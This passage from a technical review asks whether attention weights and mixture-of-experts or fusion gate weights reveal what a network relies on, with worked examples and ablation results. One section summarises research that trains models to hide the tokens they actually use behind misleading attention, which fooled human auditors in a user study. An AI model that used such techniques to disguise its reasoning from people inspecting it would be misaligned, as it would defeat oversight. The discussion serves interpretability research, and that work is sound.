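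The first experiment removed the sentence with the largest weight and, separately, another sentence chosen at random. Removing the top sentence usually had the larger effect, and the exceptions were mostly near ties. But in 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the decision. In 8% to 12%, removing the top sentence changed the decision but removing the random one did not.

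They then removed items in order of weight until the decision changed, and compared this with other orders, including one based on the gradient of the model's decision with respect to each weight. For a single logit with a linear readout $w$, that gradient is $w \cdot h_t$, the factor that an attention weight leaves out. In all 16 models with an encoder that mixes information between words or sentences, texts where the gradient order needed fewer removals than the weight order outnumbered texts where it needed more by at least 1.6 to 1. Ordering by the gradient multiplied by the weight often needed slightly fewer removals still.

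The encoder again made a large difference. In models with recurrent encoders over words, the decision often stayed the same until most of the attention weight was removed. It changed much sooner in models whose encoders combined only neighbouring words, and sooner still in models with neither kind of encoder. In that last group, ranking words by attention worked about as well as ranking them by gradient, or better. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance. This conclusion is milder than Jain and Wallace's, and the single-removal results support it.

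### The reply: weights come from a trained model

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's weak correlations but rejected the conclusion they drew from searching for alternative attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that the attention layer is trained together with the rest of the network, so experimenters should not change the attention weights independently. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained attention layer would produce them. A fair test would compare the original model with one whose own parameters produce very different attention weights on every text but the same predictions.

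Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention may provide an explanation without providing the only one ("existence does not entail exclusivity"), so finding a second doesn't prove the first false. This is a good defence of explanations that only have to be plausible to a reader. Wiegreffe and Pinter agreed that rival weights would be a problem for a faithful explanation, which has to describe how the model reached its prediction, so they looked for better rival weights.

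They first checked whether the tasks needed attention by training models with equal weights on every token. On the two news datasets, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with 1 being perfect) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. They dropped both datasets because weights that a model doesn't need can't show much about its predictions.

To find out how much attention weights vary by chance, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values. The weights stayed similar on short film-review sentences but varied widely on hospital notes of patients without diabetes, which makes the large differences that Jain and Wallace found on those notes less surprising. If the weights change from one training run to another, those from a single run can at most describe that model, not which words the task depends on.

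Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained an adversarial model. Its loss rewarded predictions close to the original model's and attention weights far from it, and a coefficient balanced the two. With moderate coefficients, the adversaries on all four remaining datasets had F1 scores about equal to the originals', while their weights differed from the originals' by an average JSD of 0.41 to 0.51. So a trained model can produce alternative weights, but the adversaries' predictions changed more than Jain and Wallace's search had suggested for weights that far apart.

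They also tested whether another model could use the information about words in the weights. They trained a simple model that processes each word separately, with its attention weights fixed in advance. The table gives F1 scores for a stronger adversary setting, where the adversary's average JSD from the original was between 0.58 and 0.65.

| Dataset | Original model | Equal weights | Adversary | Simple model, equal weights | Simple model, original's weights | Simple model, adversary's weights |
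|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.690 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.938 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Review sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.815 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.905 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple model on every dataset, so they carry information about which words are useful. On film reviews, however, the adversary predicted as well as the original model with weights that made the simple model much worse than equal weights did. This is probably because the adversary's BiLSTM could move information to whichever words received high weights, which the simple model could not do. A model's weights can therefore be a poor guide to the words it relies on, even when they are learned in training. On the diabetes dataset, the adversary lost accuracy, which again suggests that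 weights are harder to change when a few words decide the answer.

The evidence for trained adversaries comes mainly from classification. The 2022 paper *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* reports that extending the method to question answering and inference between sentences failed to produce different weights. This is roughly what we would expect from the counting argument, at least for question answering, where more possible answers mean more equations for the weights to satisfy.

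### Training a model to hide what it uses

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to put little weight on words that they needed. They marked certain tokens as "impermissible" and added a penalty to the loss,

$$-\lambda \log\Big(1 - \sum_{t \in I} \alpha_t\Big),$$

where $I$ is the set of marked tokens and $\lambda$ sets the strength. The penalty is zero when those tokens have no weight, and it grows without limit as their total weight approaches one.

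One task was to identify the gender of the person in a biography, using labels derived from the pronouns. A simple model with attention directly over word embeddings was 100% accurate and gave the pronouns 99.2% of the weight. With the penalty, the pronouns' share fell to 0.8%, but accuracy was still 99.2%. When Pruthi and colleagues hid the pronouns from the model, accuracy was only 66.8%, so the penalised model must still have been using them.

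They then set the pronouns' weights to exactly zero in the trained models. The simple model's accuracy fell to about 50%, so it had depended on the pronouns even though they had less than a hundredth of the weight. The pronouns' embeddings had grown much longer during training, which made up for the small weights, as the algebra allows. A BiLSTM trained with the same penalty still classified over 99% of the biographies correctly with the pronouns' weights at zero. It had copied the pronouns' information to neighbouring words, so it did not need longer embeddings.

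The method did not always preserve accuracy. On a sentiment task, the penalty reduced accuracy in the simple model and the BiLSTM, while BERT, a larger transformer, kept about 90% accuracy with almost no attention weight on the review itself. Pruthi and colleagues also showed three graduate students biographies with words highlighted by attention weight. The weights came from models that predicted, partly from gender, whether a person was a physician or a surgeon. The students judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw ordinary attention weights and none when they saw the manipulated ones.

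These models meet Wiegreffe and Pinter's demand, since their own attention layers produce the misleading weights. They are not evidence that ordinary training produces such weights. An auditor who reads the weights would need to know what loss the developer used, and can't learn that from the weights alone.

### Measuring the weighted vector

A weight and the size of the vector it multiplies can also offset each other when training includes no special penalty. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, analysed BERT after its ordinary training. Each attention head in a transformer computes a sum $\sum_j \alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$ for token $i$, where $f$ transforms the vector of token $j$ with learned matrices. They measured the length of each weighted vector, $\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$, instead of the weight $\alpha_{ij}$.

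Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT puts very large weights on the separator, a marker that ends each paragraph, but that changing those weights hardly affects its predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues ran 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs through BERT's 144 attention heads and found that the separator's transformed vectors tend to be short where its weights are large, with a rank correlation of −0.69 between weight and length. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06. A head can put most of its weight on the separator and still add very little to the sum it outputs. Common words also tended to have shorter vectors than rare ones, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between rarity and length. Their average weights were almost unrelated to rarity.

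Kobayashi and colleagues then used both measures to match words between German and English in a translation model. In the best layer, the error rate averaged over five training runs was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with lengths. The improvement is moderate, and the error rate with weights varied by several points between runs. Length also leaves out direction, so it is less informative than the signed quantity $g_i\,(w \cdot f_i)$ from the previous section wherever the readout is linear.

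### Tests on more recent models

Most of the classifiers in the 2019 experiments had a single attention layer that fed directly into the output, whereas current language models have many layers with many heads each. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in four language models, the largest with 3.2 billion parameters. The strongest setting raised the average attention on those tokens by 16% to 24%. Predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or the smaller of two LLaMA models, and seemed to get worse in the larger one. In OPT, the effects were mixed and roughly cancelled out.

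Dangal and Shakya conclude that attention is "descriptive rather than prescriptive", but the evidence is thin. Each LLaMA result comes from two random seeds. They checked the increase in attention only for tokens five positions back, while the null results concern tokens 40 to 90 positions back. Raising the weight of a token also tests something different from removing it, because the prediction may already reflect all the useful information from that token.

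*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) examines 59 trained models with heads whose attention appears to detect the main auxiliary verb of a sentence. Replacing those heads' attention with equal weights, or with their average pattern over the dataset, left every model with perfect accuracy on data like its training data. The models therefore did not need the original attention patterns for that task.

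Other recent work uses ablations to calibrate attention weights. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) predicts how much a language model's output would change if someone removed part of its context. Averaging attention weights over heads is unreliable for this, so the method treats each head's weight as a separate feature and learns from real ablations how much to rely on each head. It performed about as well as methods that run many ablations for each new text, with much less computation. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the idea to images, with one feature for each head in each layer. A model with 32 layers and 36 heads per layer gives 1,152 features for each image region and passage of output.

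Few researchers now defend raw attention weights as a measure of causal importance. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) calls them insufficient evidence, and *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) describes attention as more a visual aid than a definitive explanation. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) notes that methods that combine attention with gradients generally do better than attention alone. Papers that still claim attention provides "an explanation" usually test that claim. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), for example, repeats Wiegreffe and Pinter's defence, then removes the sentences with the most attention to see whether the model's predictions change.

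### From tokens to experts and branches

Engmann and colleagues cite Jain and Wallace as one of the closest precedents for their own tests of experts. However, only part of the evidence on attention applies to gates over components.

The problem of scale applies fully to gate weights and may be worse for them. One attention head transforms every token with the same matrices, whereas experts and branches usually have their own parameters, so one of them can double its output without affecting the others. Because gates are also trained jointly with the rest of the network, anyone who proposes different gate weights as a rival explanation should show that a trained network could produce them. Pruthi and colleagues' penalty also resembles the importance penalty in mixture-of-experts training, because both act directly on the weights for reasons other than accuracy. In principle, experts could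 offset the importance penalty by changing the size of their outputs, as the pronoun embeddings did.

The search for alternative weights is a much weaker objection when there are few components. If the weights sum to 1 and the component outputs are fixed, the weights of $n$ components can vary in $n - 2$ directions without changing a single logit. A fusion network with two branches has no such directions. For example, if the branches push the logit by 3 and −1, only weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give a logit of 1. With two branches, different weights can give the same prediction only if the branches change too, or if both push the logit equally.

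Unlike attention, a top-k router also leaves some experts out entirely, whereas a softmax over tokens gives every token some weight, however small. Ruling out those experts does not help to rank the ones the router selects.

Much of the evidence against attention also depends on encoders that mix information between tokens before the attention layer. Experts in the same layer receive the same input and cannot pass their outputs to one another before the gate combines them. They are more like encoders that process each word separately, where attention agreed much better with gradients and with the effects of removal. Experts can still learn overlapping functions from their shared input, so removing one may change little. Fusion networks that exchange information between branches before the gate have the same problem as the BiLSTM, because a branch with almost no weight may already have passed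 information that affects the prediction to another branch.

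## Statistics of trained gates and what near-uniform weights show

Papers on gated networks often report the gate weights averaged over a test set, because computing these averages takes a few lines of code and is easier than running an experiment to find out whether the network needs its gate weights. If the averages are nearly equal, the usual conclusion is that the network uses all its components.

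### Two published readings of balanced weights

*Mitigating Strong-Modality Collapse in Multimodal Learning via Inverted Asymmetric Fusion* (Kenneth, Khosmood and Edalat, 2026) describes a network that detects humour and sarcasm in video clips from the transcript, the sound and the picture. Each input has its own classifier, and the network adds the three classifiers' logits using weights that a softmax gate sets for each clip. The strongest input reaches its classifier unchanged, while the other two first take in information from it through attention.

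On UR-FUNNY, a collection of TED talk excerpts labelled as funny or not, the average weights were 0.372 for text, 0.310 for audio and 0.318 for video. Kenneth and colleagues considered this consistent with "more balanced cross-modal cues". No average weight exceeded 0.53 across nine versions of the network on three datasets. They took this as a sign that the network preserves "multimodal integration" and has not come to rely on a single input.

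Kenneth and colleagues also measured accuracy without each input. Some of these comparisons give an input a different role in the design, so they appear to have trained new networks for them, which would make the accuracy losses retraining effects. The table shows these losses in percentage points for the most accurate version with a learned gate on each dataset. MultiHuSE contains five styles of humour, and MUStARD contains sarcasm from sitcoms.

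| Dataset | Text weight | Loss without text | Audio weight | Loss without audio | Video weight | Loss without video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UR-FUNNY | 0.372 | 5.43 | 0.310 | 5.43 | 0.318 | 1.81 |
| MultiHuSE | 0.412 | 12.21 | 0.197 | 1.45 | 0.391 | 1.49 |
| MUStARD | 0.103 | 0.72 | 0.470 | 3.76 | 0.428 | 3.76 |

On MUStARD, removing the input with the smallest weight also reduces performance the least. On UR-FUNNY, audio and video have almost the same weight, but removing audio reduces accuracy three times as much as removing video. On MultiHuSE, text and video have similar weights, but removing text reduces accuracy about eight times as much as removing video.

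Some of the smaller losses could be due to chance. The UR-FUNNY test set has 994 excerpts, so 1.81 points is 18 excerpts, and the full network's accuracy of 70.72% comes from the best of five random seeds; the five seeds averaged 69.70%. Video may therefore add very little on UR-FUNNY despite having nearly a third of the weight. The loss of 12 points on MultiHuSE is much too large to explain this way.

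*Bi-Bimodal Modality Fusion for Correlation-Controlled Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* interprets comparable gate weights using one example, a sentence from an online video in which the speaker calls something "sort of lighthearted". The network pairs text with video and text with audio. Within each pair, one gate sets how much of its own representation an input keeps, and another sets how much it takes from its partner. Both gates have a separate sigmoid weight for each coordinate, so the weights need not sum to one. The paper hypothesizes that an input that keeps more than it takes is the more important of the pair. The two sets of weights were comparable for this sentence, so the paper infers that the network depends similarly on both inputs.

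The same paper also tests networks that receive only two of the three inputs, on a dataset of 23,453 video segments. Accuracy at telling positive from negative segments was 86.2% with all the inputs, 85.6% without audio, 85.5% without video and 71.1% without text. Text therefore matters far more than the other inputs over the whole dataset, though these results cannot refute a claim about a single sentence. A network without the gates reached 85.8%, so the model hardly needs them. Their weights are therefore weak evidence about its predictions, as with the news datasets that Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped.

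### What entropy and effective usage measure

A single number can summarise how evenly a gate spreads its weights. Veselý and Jitaru (2026), in *Do Mixture-of-Experts Routers Benefit from Ensembling?*, define the normalised entropy $H$ and the effective usage $U$ of the weights $g_1, \dots, g_M$ of $M$ components as

$$H = -\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} g_i \ln g_i}{\ln M}, \qquad U = \frac{M^{H} - 1}{M - 1}.$$

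$H$ is the entropy that Krishnamurthy and colleagues used, divided by its maximum, so equal weights give $H = 1$. $M^H$ is the effective number of components, meaning the number of equally weighted components that would have the same entropy. $U$ rescales $M^H$ to run from 0 to 1.

For the UR-FUNNY averages, the numerator is 1.095 and $\ln 3$ is 1.099, so $H$ is 0.997. The effective number of components is $3^{0.997}$, or 2.99, and $U$ is $1.99/2$, or 99.5%.

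The usage formula contains only the weights, so it gives the same value whether a component's output decides the prediction or is always zero. A usage of 99.5% therefore doesn't show that 99.5% of the network's capacity is in use. In the earlier example of two networks with identical outputs, the one with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 has a usage of 100%, although its second component has no effect on any decision. The rescaled network, with weights of 0.1 and 0.9, has a usage of 38%.

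Veselý and Jitaru state that their measures "quantify weight concentration, not the fraction of experts executed". Their experiments also show that higher usage does not necessarily mean better predictions. They trained small mixtures of experts on two image classification tasks and two regression tasks. Fixed equal weights, which have a usage of 100% by definition, gave worse results than a learned router on all four tasks. On SVHN, a dataset of house number photographs, replacing the fixed weights with one router improved validation performance by about 20%.

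### Average weights and the weights for each input

Suppose a gate gives its two components weights of (1, 0) for half of the inputs and (0, 1) for the other half. Its average weights are (0.5, 0.5), the same as for a gate that always gives each component 0.5, but only the second gate ever combines the two components' outputs. Setting component 1's output to zero would make the first network's sum zero on half of the inputs and leave it unchanged on the rest. In the second network, it would remove a weighted term from every sum.

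Veselý and Jitaru distinguish the two cases by computing usage in two ways. Global usage is $U$ computed from the weights averaged over inputs, while local usage is $U$ computed for each input and then averaged. Both gates have a global usage of 100%, but local usage is 0% for the alternating gate and 100% for the constant one.

This undermines the inference from the maximum of 0.53. The network with that maximum, a version trained on MUStARD, had average weights of 0.530 for audio, 0.276 for video and 0.194 for text. A gate that gave all its weight to the audio classifier for 53.0% of the clips, to the video classifier for 27.6% and to the text classifier for 19.4% would have the same averages without combining the classifiers for any clip.

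Some of Kenneth and colleagues' example clips from MultiHuSE come close to this. For one headline-style sentence, the gate gave weights of 0.970 to text, 0.006 to audio and 0.024 to video, a usage of 8%. For the greeting "Tomorrow is 2-22-22. Happy Tuesday!" it gave audio a weight of 0.856. The same version's average weights have a usage of 93%, using the text average of 0.412 from the paper's table (the discussion of the examples gives about 0.51). The paper's twelve clips are chosen examples, so they do not show how common such lopsided weights are.

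Averaging tends to make gate weights look more uniform, because the entropy of an average is never lower than the average of the entropies. This also applies to averages over training runs. The MultiHuSE and MUStARD figures are averages over five separately trained gates, so a higher weight on audio in one run can offset a higher weight on video in another.

The alternating pattern also occurs in trained networks. Veselý and Jitaru used up to 32 routers, each computing its own weights for the same experts. When they combined these weights with an arithmetic mean, adding routers made the weights for individual inputs more even. When they used a geometric mean, the combined weights on the regression tasks came close to selecting a single expert for each input, but the experts' average weights across the whole validation set were still roughly equal.

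### Causes of near-uniform weights other than use

A gate's weights can also be nearly equal for every input, not just on average. Several features of training produce such weights, whether or not the network needs all its components.

Many gates begin with equal weights. If all the parameters of the gate's last layer start at zero, all $M$ components get a score of zero and the softmax gives each a weight of $1/M$. Small random parameters have nearly the same effect. With two components, for example, scores of 0.05 and −0.05 give weights of 0.525 and 0.475. To reach weights of 0.9 and 0.1, training has to create a difference of about 2.2 between the scores.

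Training may barely move the weights away from uniform if the components give similar outputs. The derivative of the sum $y$ with respect to a score is $g_i(f_i - y)$. If two components with equal weights output 2.0 and 2.1, then $y$ is 2.05 and the derivative for the first is −0.025. If they output 0 and 4, it is −1, which is 40 times as large. When the outputs are identical, the derivative is zero and the weights stay where they started. Removing one component and rescaling the other's weight would then leave $y$ unchanged. The weights are equal in this case because the components are interchangeable, which is a reason to think that the network doesn't need both.

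Gradients can also cancel when the components differ greatly. Suppose component 1 gives the right answer for half of the inputs and component 2 for the other half, but nothing in the gate's input indicates which half an example belongs to. Half of the examples push component 1's score up and the other half push it down, so the weights stay near 0.5. Each component supplies information that the other lacks, but the gate weights are the same as in the redundant network, so an engineer cannot tell from them which situation applies.

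The softmax may include a temperature $\tau$, which divides every score before the exponential. In the first example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 gave weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. With $\tau = 10$, the same scores give weights of 0.367, 0.332 and 0.301, with a usage of 99.5%, the same as for the UR-FUNNY averages. The gate could undo this effect by learning scores ten times as large, but a short training run or a penalty on large parameters may prevent that.

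An entropy term in the loss works much like a temperature. Suppose the loss would fall by $a_i$ if component $i$ had all the weight, and that it falls in proportion for smaller weights. If the designer also subtracts $\beta$ times the entropy of the weights from the loss, the best weights are

$$g_i = \frac{e^{a_i/\beta}}{\sum_j e^{a_j/\beta}},$$

so $\beta$ takes the place of the temperature. With $\beta = 1$, a component that lowers the loss by 0.4 gets a weight of 0.525 and one that lowers it by 0.3 gets 0.475. With $\beta = 0.01$, the better component would get practically all the weight. The difference in quality between the components is the same in both cases.

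Load-balancing losses, such as the importance penalty of Shazeer and colleagues, act on the average weights instead. Veselý and Jitaru add the following penalty to the loss for each batch of training examples:

$$\lambda\, \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} u_i^2 - 1/M}{1 - 1/M},$$

where $u_i$ is the average weight of expert $i$ over the batch and $\lambda$ is 0.2. The penalty is zero when the averages are equal and reaches $\lambda$ when one expert has all the weight. With two experts and averages of 0.9 and 0.1, it is $0.2 \times 0.64$, or 0.128.

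This formula doesn't include the experts' outputs or the correct answers, so the penalty favors balance even if some experts are useless. If all the experts are equally good, the penalty alone determines the average weights. It would be circular to train a router with such a penalty and then cite its balanced averages as evidence that the task needs every expert. The penalty also doesn't limit the weights for individual inputs, since the alternating gate described above has equal averages and incurs no penalty.

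The penalty does not always produce balance. Veselý and Jitaru found that global usage on the validation set was near its maximum for the regression tasks but lower for the image tasks, especially SVHN. They suggest that the penalty may have been too weak relative to the classification loss, or that the routers may have learned patterns that did not carry over from the training images. Averages that stay uneven despite a penalty are better evidence of what suits the task than even averages are.

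Kenneth and colleagues' training procedure may also spread the weights more evenly. After the first 15 passes through the data, it hides one input in 30% of the training samples and two inputs in another 30%, to prevent the network from relying too much on any one input. The gate can respond to a missing input, so its weights for complete clips may not change. Still, the procedure pushes the network to develop all three classifiers, regardless of which cues are useful in complete clips.

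### Small weights on inputs that matter

A small weight also doesn't prove that a network ignores a component. Wang and Shang (2026), in *PQFA*, trained a network to predict film genres on MM-IMDb, the dataset of posters and plot summaries that Arevalo and colleagues used. Their gate has the same form as Arevalo and colleagues', with a separate value for each of 128 coordinates, and values above 0.5 favour the text. The values vary widely but centre below 0.5, so the image side gets somewhat more weight overall, as it does in the averages for most genres.

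Wang and Shang also removed inputs from the trained network. They measured performance by micro-F1, which pools the decisions on all films and genres and has a maximum of 100. With complete inputs, the score was 68.28. When they replaced 90% of the posters, which had the larger gate weight, with blank images, the score fell by about 4 points to 64.19. When they replaced 90% of the plot summaries, which had the smaller weight, with empty text, it fell by about 31 points to 36.96.

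Blank inputs are unlike anything in the training data, which may account for part of each loss. But networks trained on only one input show the same imbalance, with 63.88 for text and 32.63 for images.

Attention between the two inputs probably explains this. In each layer before the gate, the text vectors first draw on the image, and then the image vectors draw on the updated text. The image-side vector therefore already contains information from the plot summary when the gate weights it. Wang and Shang describe the gate values as "routing weights between two cross-modal representation streams" and warn against treating them as the causal importance of the raw text and image. They add that removing the text can hurt performance more than removing the image, even though the gate gives the text side less weight, because the two analyses measure different things.

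Arevalo and colleagues' network processed the plot and poster separately before the gate, and its gate gave more weight to the plot for most genres. The two gates therefore give more weight to different inputs on the same task, although plots predict genres better than posters do. Either network's weights alone would not show which input the task depends on more.

*GHIML* (Xu, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar difficulty in a network that assigns photographs of the seafloor to a hierarchy of categories, from broad groups to specific organisms. A vision-language model writes captions for each photograph, and the network has one branch for the image, one for the captions and one that combines the two through attention. Its router produces a separate softmax over the three branches for every category, so a dataset with 293 categories has 293 sets of weights for each photograph.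 A small weight on the caption branch would not show that the network ignores the captions, since they also reach the prediction through the combined branch.

To find out what the captions contribute, Xu and colleagues ablated the caption information specific to each photograph and measured how two scores changed. The first, macro-F1, measures how well the network detects each category, averaged over categories. The second measures how close the predicted categories are to the correct ones in the hierarchy and penalises predicting too many. On the datasets of marine organisms, where one photograph may have several labels, macro-F1 did not change but the second score fell. On iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of land species with one label each, macro-F1 fell by 18.7%.

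Whether the captions are "used" therefore depends on the score and the dataset. A gate weight isn't defined in terms of either, so it could not have shown that the captions help the seafloor model choose roughly the right region of the hierarchy but don't help it detect individual categories.

### What the statistics do establish

Weight statistics are conclusive when a router gives unselected experts a weight of exactly zero, because this excludes their outputs whatever the values. If a top-k router never selects an expert on a dataset, removing that expert changes none of the network's outputs on that dataset. If a router with $k = 1$ sends every input to the same expert, the network has collapsed onto that expert and the others contribute nothing. These conclusions apply only to the inputs in the dataset, because inputs in a different language or on a different subject might activate an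 expert that was idle before.

Average weights can also rule out this kind of collapse. In Kenneth and colleagues' networks, no average exceeds 0.53, so the gate cannot be putting nearly all the weight on the same classifier for nearly every clip. But even a classifier that receives most of the weight may depend on several inputs, because in their design the weaker inputs draw on the strongest one through attention before the gate combines the logits.

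The weights for individual inputs also show how much a gate responds to its input. If we treat each gate weight as the probability of choosing that component, the mutual information between the input and the choice of component is the entropy of the average weights minus the average entropy of the weights for each input. When the entropies are not divided by $\ln M$, this is zero for a gate with constant weights and $\ln 2$, or 0.69, for the alternating gate with two components. A high value means that the gate treats different inputs differently, but a gate that assigned inputs to components arbitrarily could also have a high value.

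Wang and Shang drew a conclusion of this limited kind from their gate. Its values varied much more across coordinates than its average did across films, so they inferred that it neither applies one fixed ratio nor selects one input outright. This inference requires no assumption about what the text and image vectors contain.

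## Gate weights compared with the measured quality of each component

Entropies and averages describe only the weights, not the components. When the weights are static, researchers can also test each component separately and check whether the better ones have the larger weights. One group did this for operations in architecture search and another for the layers of speech models. Both found that the component with the largest weight was often not the best.

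### Choosing operations in architecture search

DARTS trains a network called a supernet, in which every connection, or edge, applies a weighted mixture of candidate operations. In the standard version for images, each edge has seven operations: four convolutions, two kinds of pooling and a skip connection, which passes its input on unchanged. After training, DARTS keeps the operation with the largest weight on each edge and the two strongest edges into each node.

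Researchers soon doubted this rule. *Exploiting Operation Importance for Differentiable Neural Architecture Search* (2019) argued that the weights do not accurately reflect how important each operation is, and combined the weights with a score based on validation accuracy. *Stabilizing Differentiable Architecture Search via Perturbation-based Regularization* (2020) tested DARTS on four reduced sets of operations (S1 to S4). On S1 and S3, none of the operations that DARTS chose had trainable parameters, which limits what the final network can learn. Most researchers blamed such failures on the way DARTS trains the supernet.

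Wang, Cheng and colleagues suspected the selection rule instead in *Rethinking Architecture Selection in Differentiable NAS* (2021). To measure an operation's strength, they kept only that operation on its edge, fine-tuned the rest of the supernet until it converged again, and recorded the validation accuracy. They did this for three random edges of one supernet and six more edges, each from a separately trained supernet. The operations' ranking by weight did not reliably match their ranking by accuracy, and some operations with small weights were among the strongest.

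Nine edges is a small sample, but Wang and colleagues also tested every edge on S2, where the only choices are a skip connection and a convolution. The skip connection had the larger weight on 12 of the 14 edges, but the convolution gave higher accuracy on seven of the 14. The two criteria therefore agreed on at most nine edges, and tossing a coin for each edge would give seven agreements on average.

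### Selection by removal

Fine-tuning the supernet separately for every operation takes a lot of computation, so Wang and colleagues chose operations with a cheaper test:

1. Pick an edge at random.
2. Remove each of its operations in turn, leave the others in place, and measure the supernet's validation accuracy.
3. Keep the operation whose removal lowers the accuracy most and delete the rest.
4. Train the supernet for five more passes through the data, then go on to another edge.

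They then chose the edges in the same way, keeping the two edges into each node whose removal did the most damage. When an edge has only two operations, removing one means keeping the other, so the test that takes less compute is the same as the original test without the fine-tuning.

The table shows the test error of the final networks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. SDARTS and SGAS are variants of DARTS, and NAS-Bench-201 is a collection of architectures whose accuracy researchers can look up. For the last column, Wang and colleagues kept all the gate weights equal while they trained the supernet.

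| Search method or space | Largest weight | Removal | Removal, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARTS, standard space | 3.00% | 2.61% | 2.87% |
| SDARTS | 2.67% | 2.54% | – |
| SGAS | 2.66% | 2.56% | – |
| DARTS on S1 | 3.84% | 3.50% | 2.86% |
| DARTS on S2 | 4.85% | 2.79% | 2.59% |
| DARTS on S3 | 3.34% | 2.49% | 2.52% |
| DARTS on S4 | 7.20% | 2.64% | 2.58% |
| DARTS on NAS-Bench-201 | 45.7% | 11.89% | 6.20% |

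Some of the improvement comes from the extra training between choices. When Wang and colleagues kept that training but chose the operation with the largest weight, the error on the standard space was 2.85%. The removal test therefore accounts for 0.24 of the 0.39 points gained on that space. The gain for SGAS could be due to chance, because its original error varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.24 points. The gains on S4 and NAS-Bench-201 are far too large to be due to chance. On S4, the alternative to a convolution is an operation that outputs random noise, and the removal test chose the convolution on edges where the noise had the larger weight.

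The last column is the strongest evidence against the idea that weights measure usefulness. Equal weights contain no information about which operation is better. Even with equal weights, the removal test found operations that made better final networks than the operations with the largest learned weights did, in all six spaces.

### Why skip connections get large weights

Wang and colleagues also explained why training might give skip connections large weights even if nothing goes wrong. In some networks with skip connections, successive layers refine the same features instead of computing new ones. Swapping layers should then do little harm, which they tested on a DARTS supernet. Swapping two edges in every cell, the repeated building block of the supernet, lowered its accuracy from 88.4% to 81.1%. Swapping layers in VGG, a network without skip connections, lowered its accuracy from 92.7%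 to 9.8%, about the level of guessing.

Suppose, then, that every edge estimates the same ideal features $m^*$. An edge with input $x$ and convolution output $o(x)$ computes

$$\bar m = \theta_s\, x + \theta_c\, o(x), \qquad \theta_s + \theta_c = 1,$$

where $\theta_s$ and $\theta_c$ are the weights of the skip connection and the convolution. Let the errors $x - m^*$ and $o(x) - m^*$ have variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$. The error of the mixture then has variance

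$$V = \theta_s^2\, a + \theta_c^2\, b + 2\theta_s\theta_c\, c.$$

Substituting $1 - \theta_s$ for $\theta_c$ and setting the derivative to zero gives the weights with the smallest error:

$$\theta_s = \frac{b - c}{a + b - 2c}, \qquad \theta_c = \frac{a - c}{a + b - 2c}.$$

If the errors are uncorrelated, $c$ is zero and each weight is proportional to the inverse of its operation's error variance. Statisticians average measurements of unequal precision in the same way. With error variances of 1 for the skip connection and 4 for the convolution, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the mixture has an error variance of 0.8, lower than either operation's.

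The convolution computes its output from $x$, so the two errors are probably correlated. A covariance of 0.5 would change the weights to 0.875 and 0.125, and a covariance of 1 would reduce the convolution's weight to 0. The skip connection gets the larger weight whenever $a$ is smaller than $b$, regardless of the covariance.

The main text of the paper loosely describes the scores, the numbers that go into the softmax, as proportional to the error variance of the other operation. The proof in the appendix derives the formulas above for the weights that come out of the softmax, then takes logarithms to get the scores. The proportionality therefore holds for the weights, and only if the errors are uncorrelated. Scores of 4 and 1 would give weights of 0.95 and 0.05, while weights proportional to 4 and 1 would be 0.8 and 0.2, though the order is the same.

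Wang and colleagues argued that $a$ is the smaller variance in a well-trained supernet because the input to an edge is usually the complete mixture from an earlier edge, while the convolution's output is only one part of a mixture. They also observed that the skip connections' lead in weight grew as the supernet became more accurate.

Under these assumptions, the weights rank the operations by how much removing each one raises the error variance. Removing the skip connection and giving the convolution all the weight raises the variance from 0.8 to 4, while removing the convolution raises it only to 1. The first increase is 3.2 and the second is 0.2, a ratio of 16, although the skip connection's weight is only 4 times the convolution's. In general, the ratio of the increases is the square of the ratio of the weights, $(b-c)^2/(a-c)^2$.

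The weight does not, however, show which operation the final network should keep. The skip connection's error is small because operations on earlier edges have already improved its input. If DARTS keeps the skip connection on every edge, no convolutions remain to make that improvement. The calculation applies to one edge with the others held fixed, but a designer has to choose operations for all the edges together.

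The weights in trained supernets also differ from the calculation. If they ranked operations on every edge by the effect of removing them, the removal test would choose the operations with the largest weights, but it did not on S2 and S4. Some of the difference may arise because Wang and colleagues trained the supernet further after each choice, so later removals were tested on a changed network. This explanation is less convincing for S4, because noise unrelated to the input is a very poor estimate of any features and should get a larger weight than the convolution only if the convolution is even worse. The proposition plausibly explains the weights of skip connections, but not all DARTS weights.

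### Later architecture search

Zhang, Huang and Wang (2021), in *Connection Sensitivity Matters for Training-free DARTS*, accepted that trained weights are unreliable and instead scored each operation before any training. They also criticised methods that remove an operation and measure the change in a score summed over all the supernet's parameters, rather than the change in accuracy. Removing an operation with many parameters tends to change this sum more, so these methods favour large operations.

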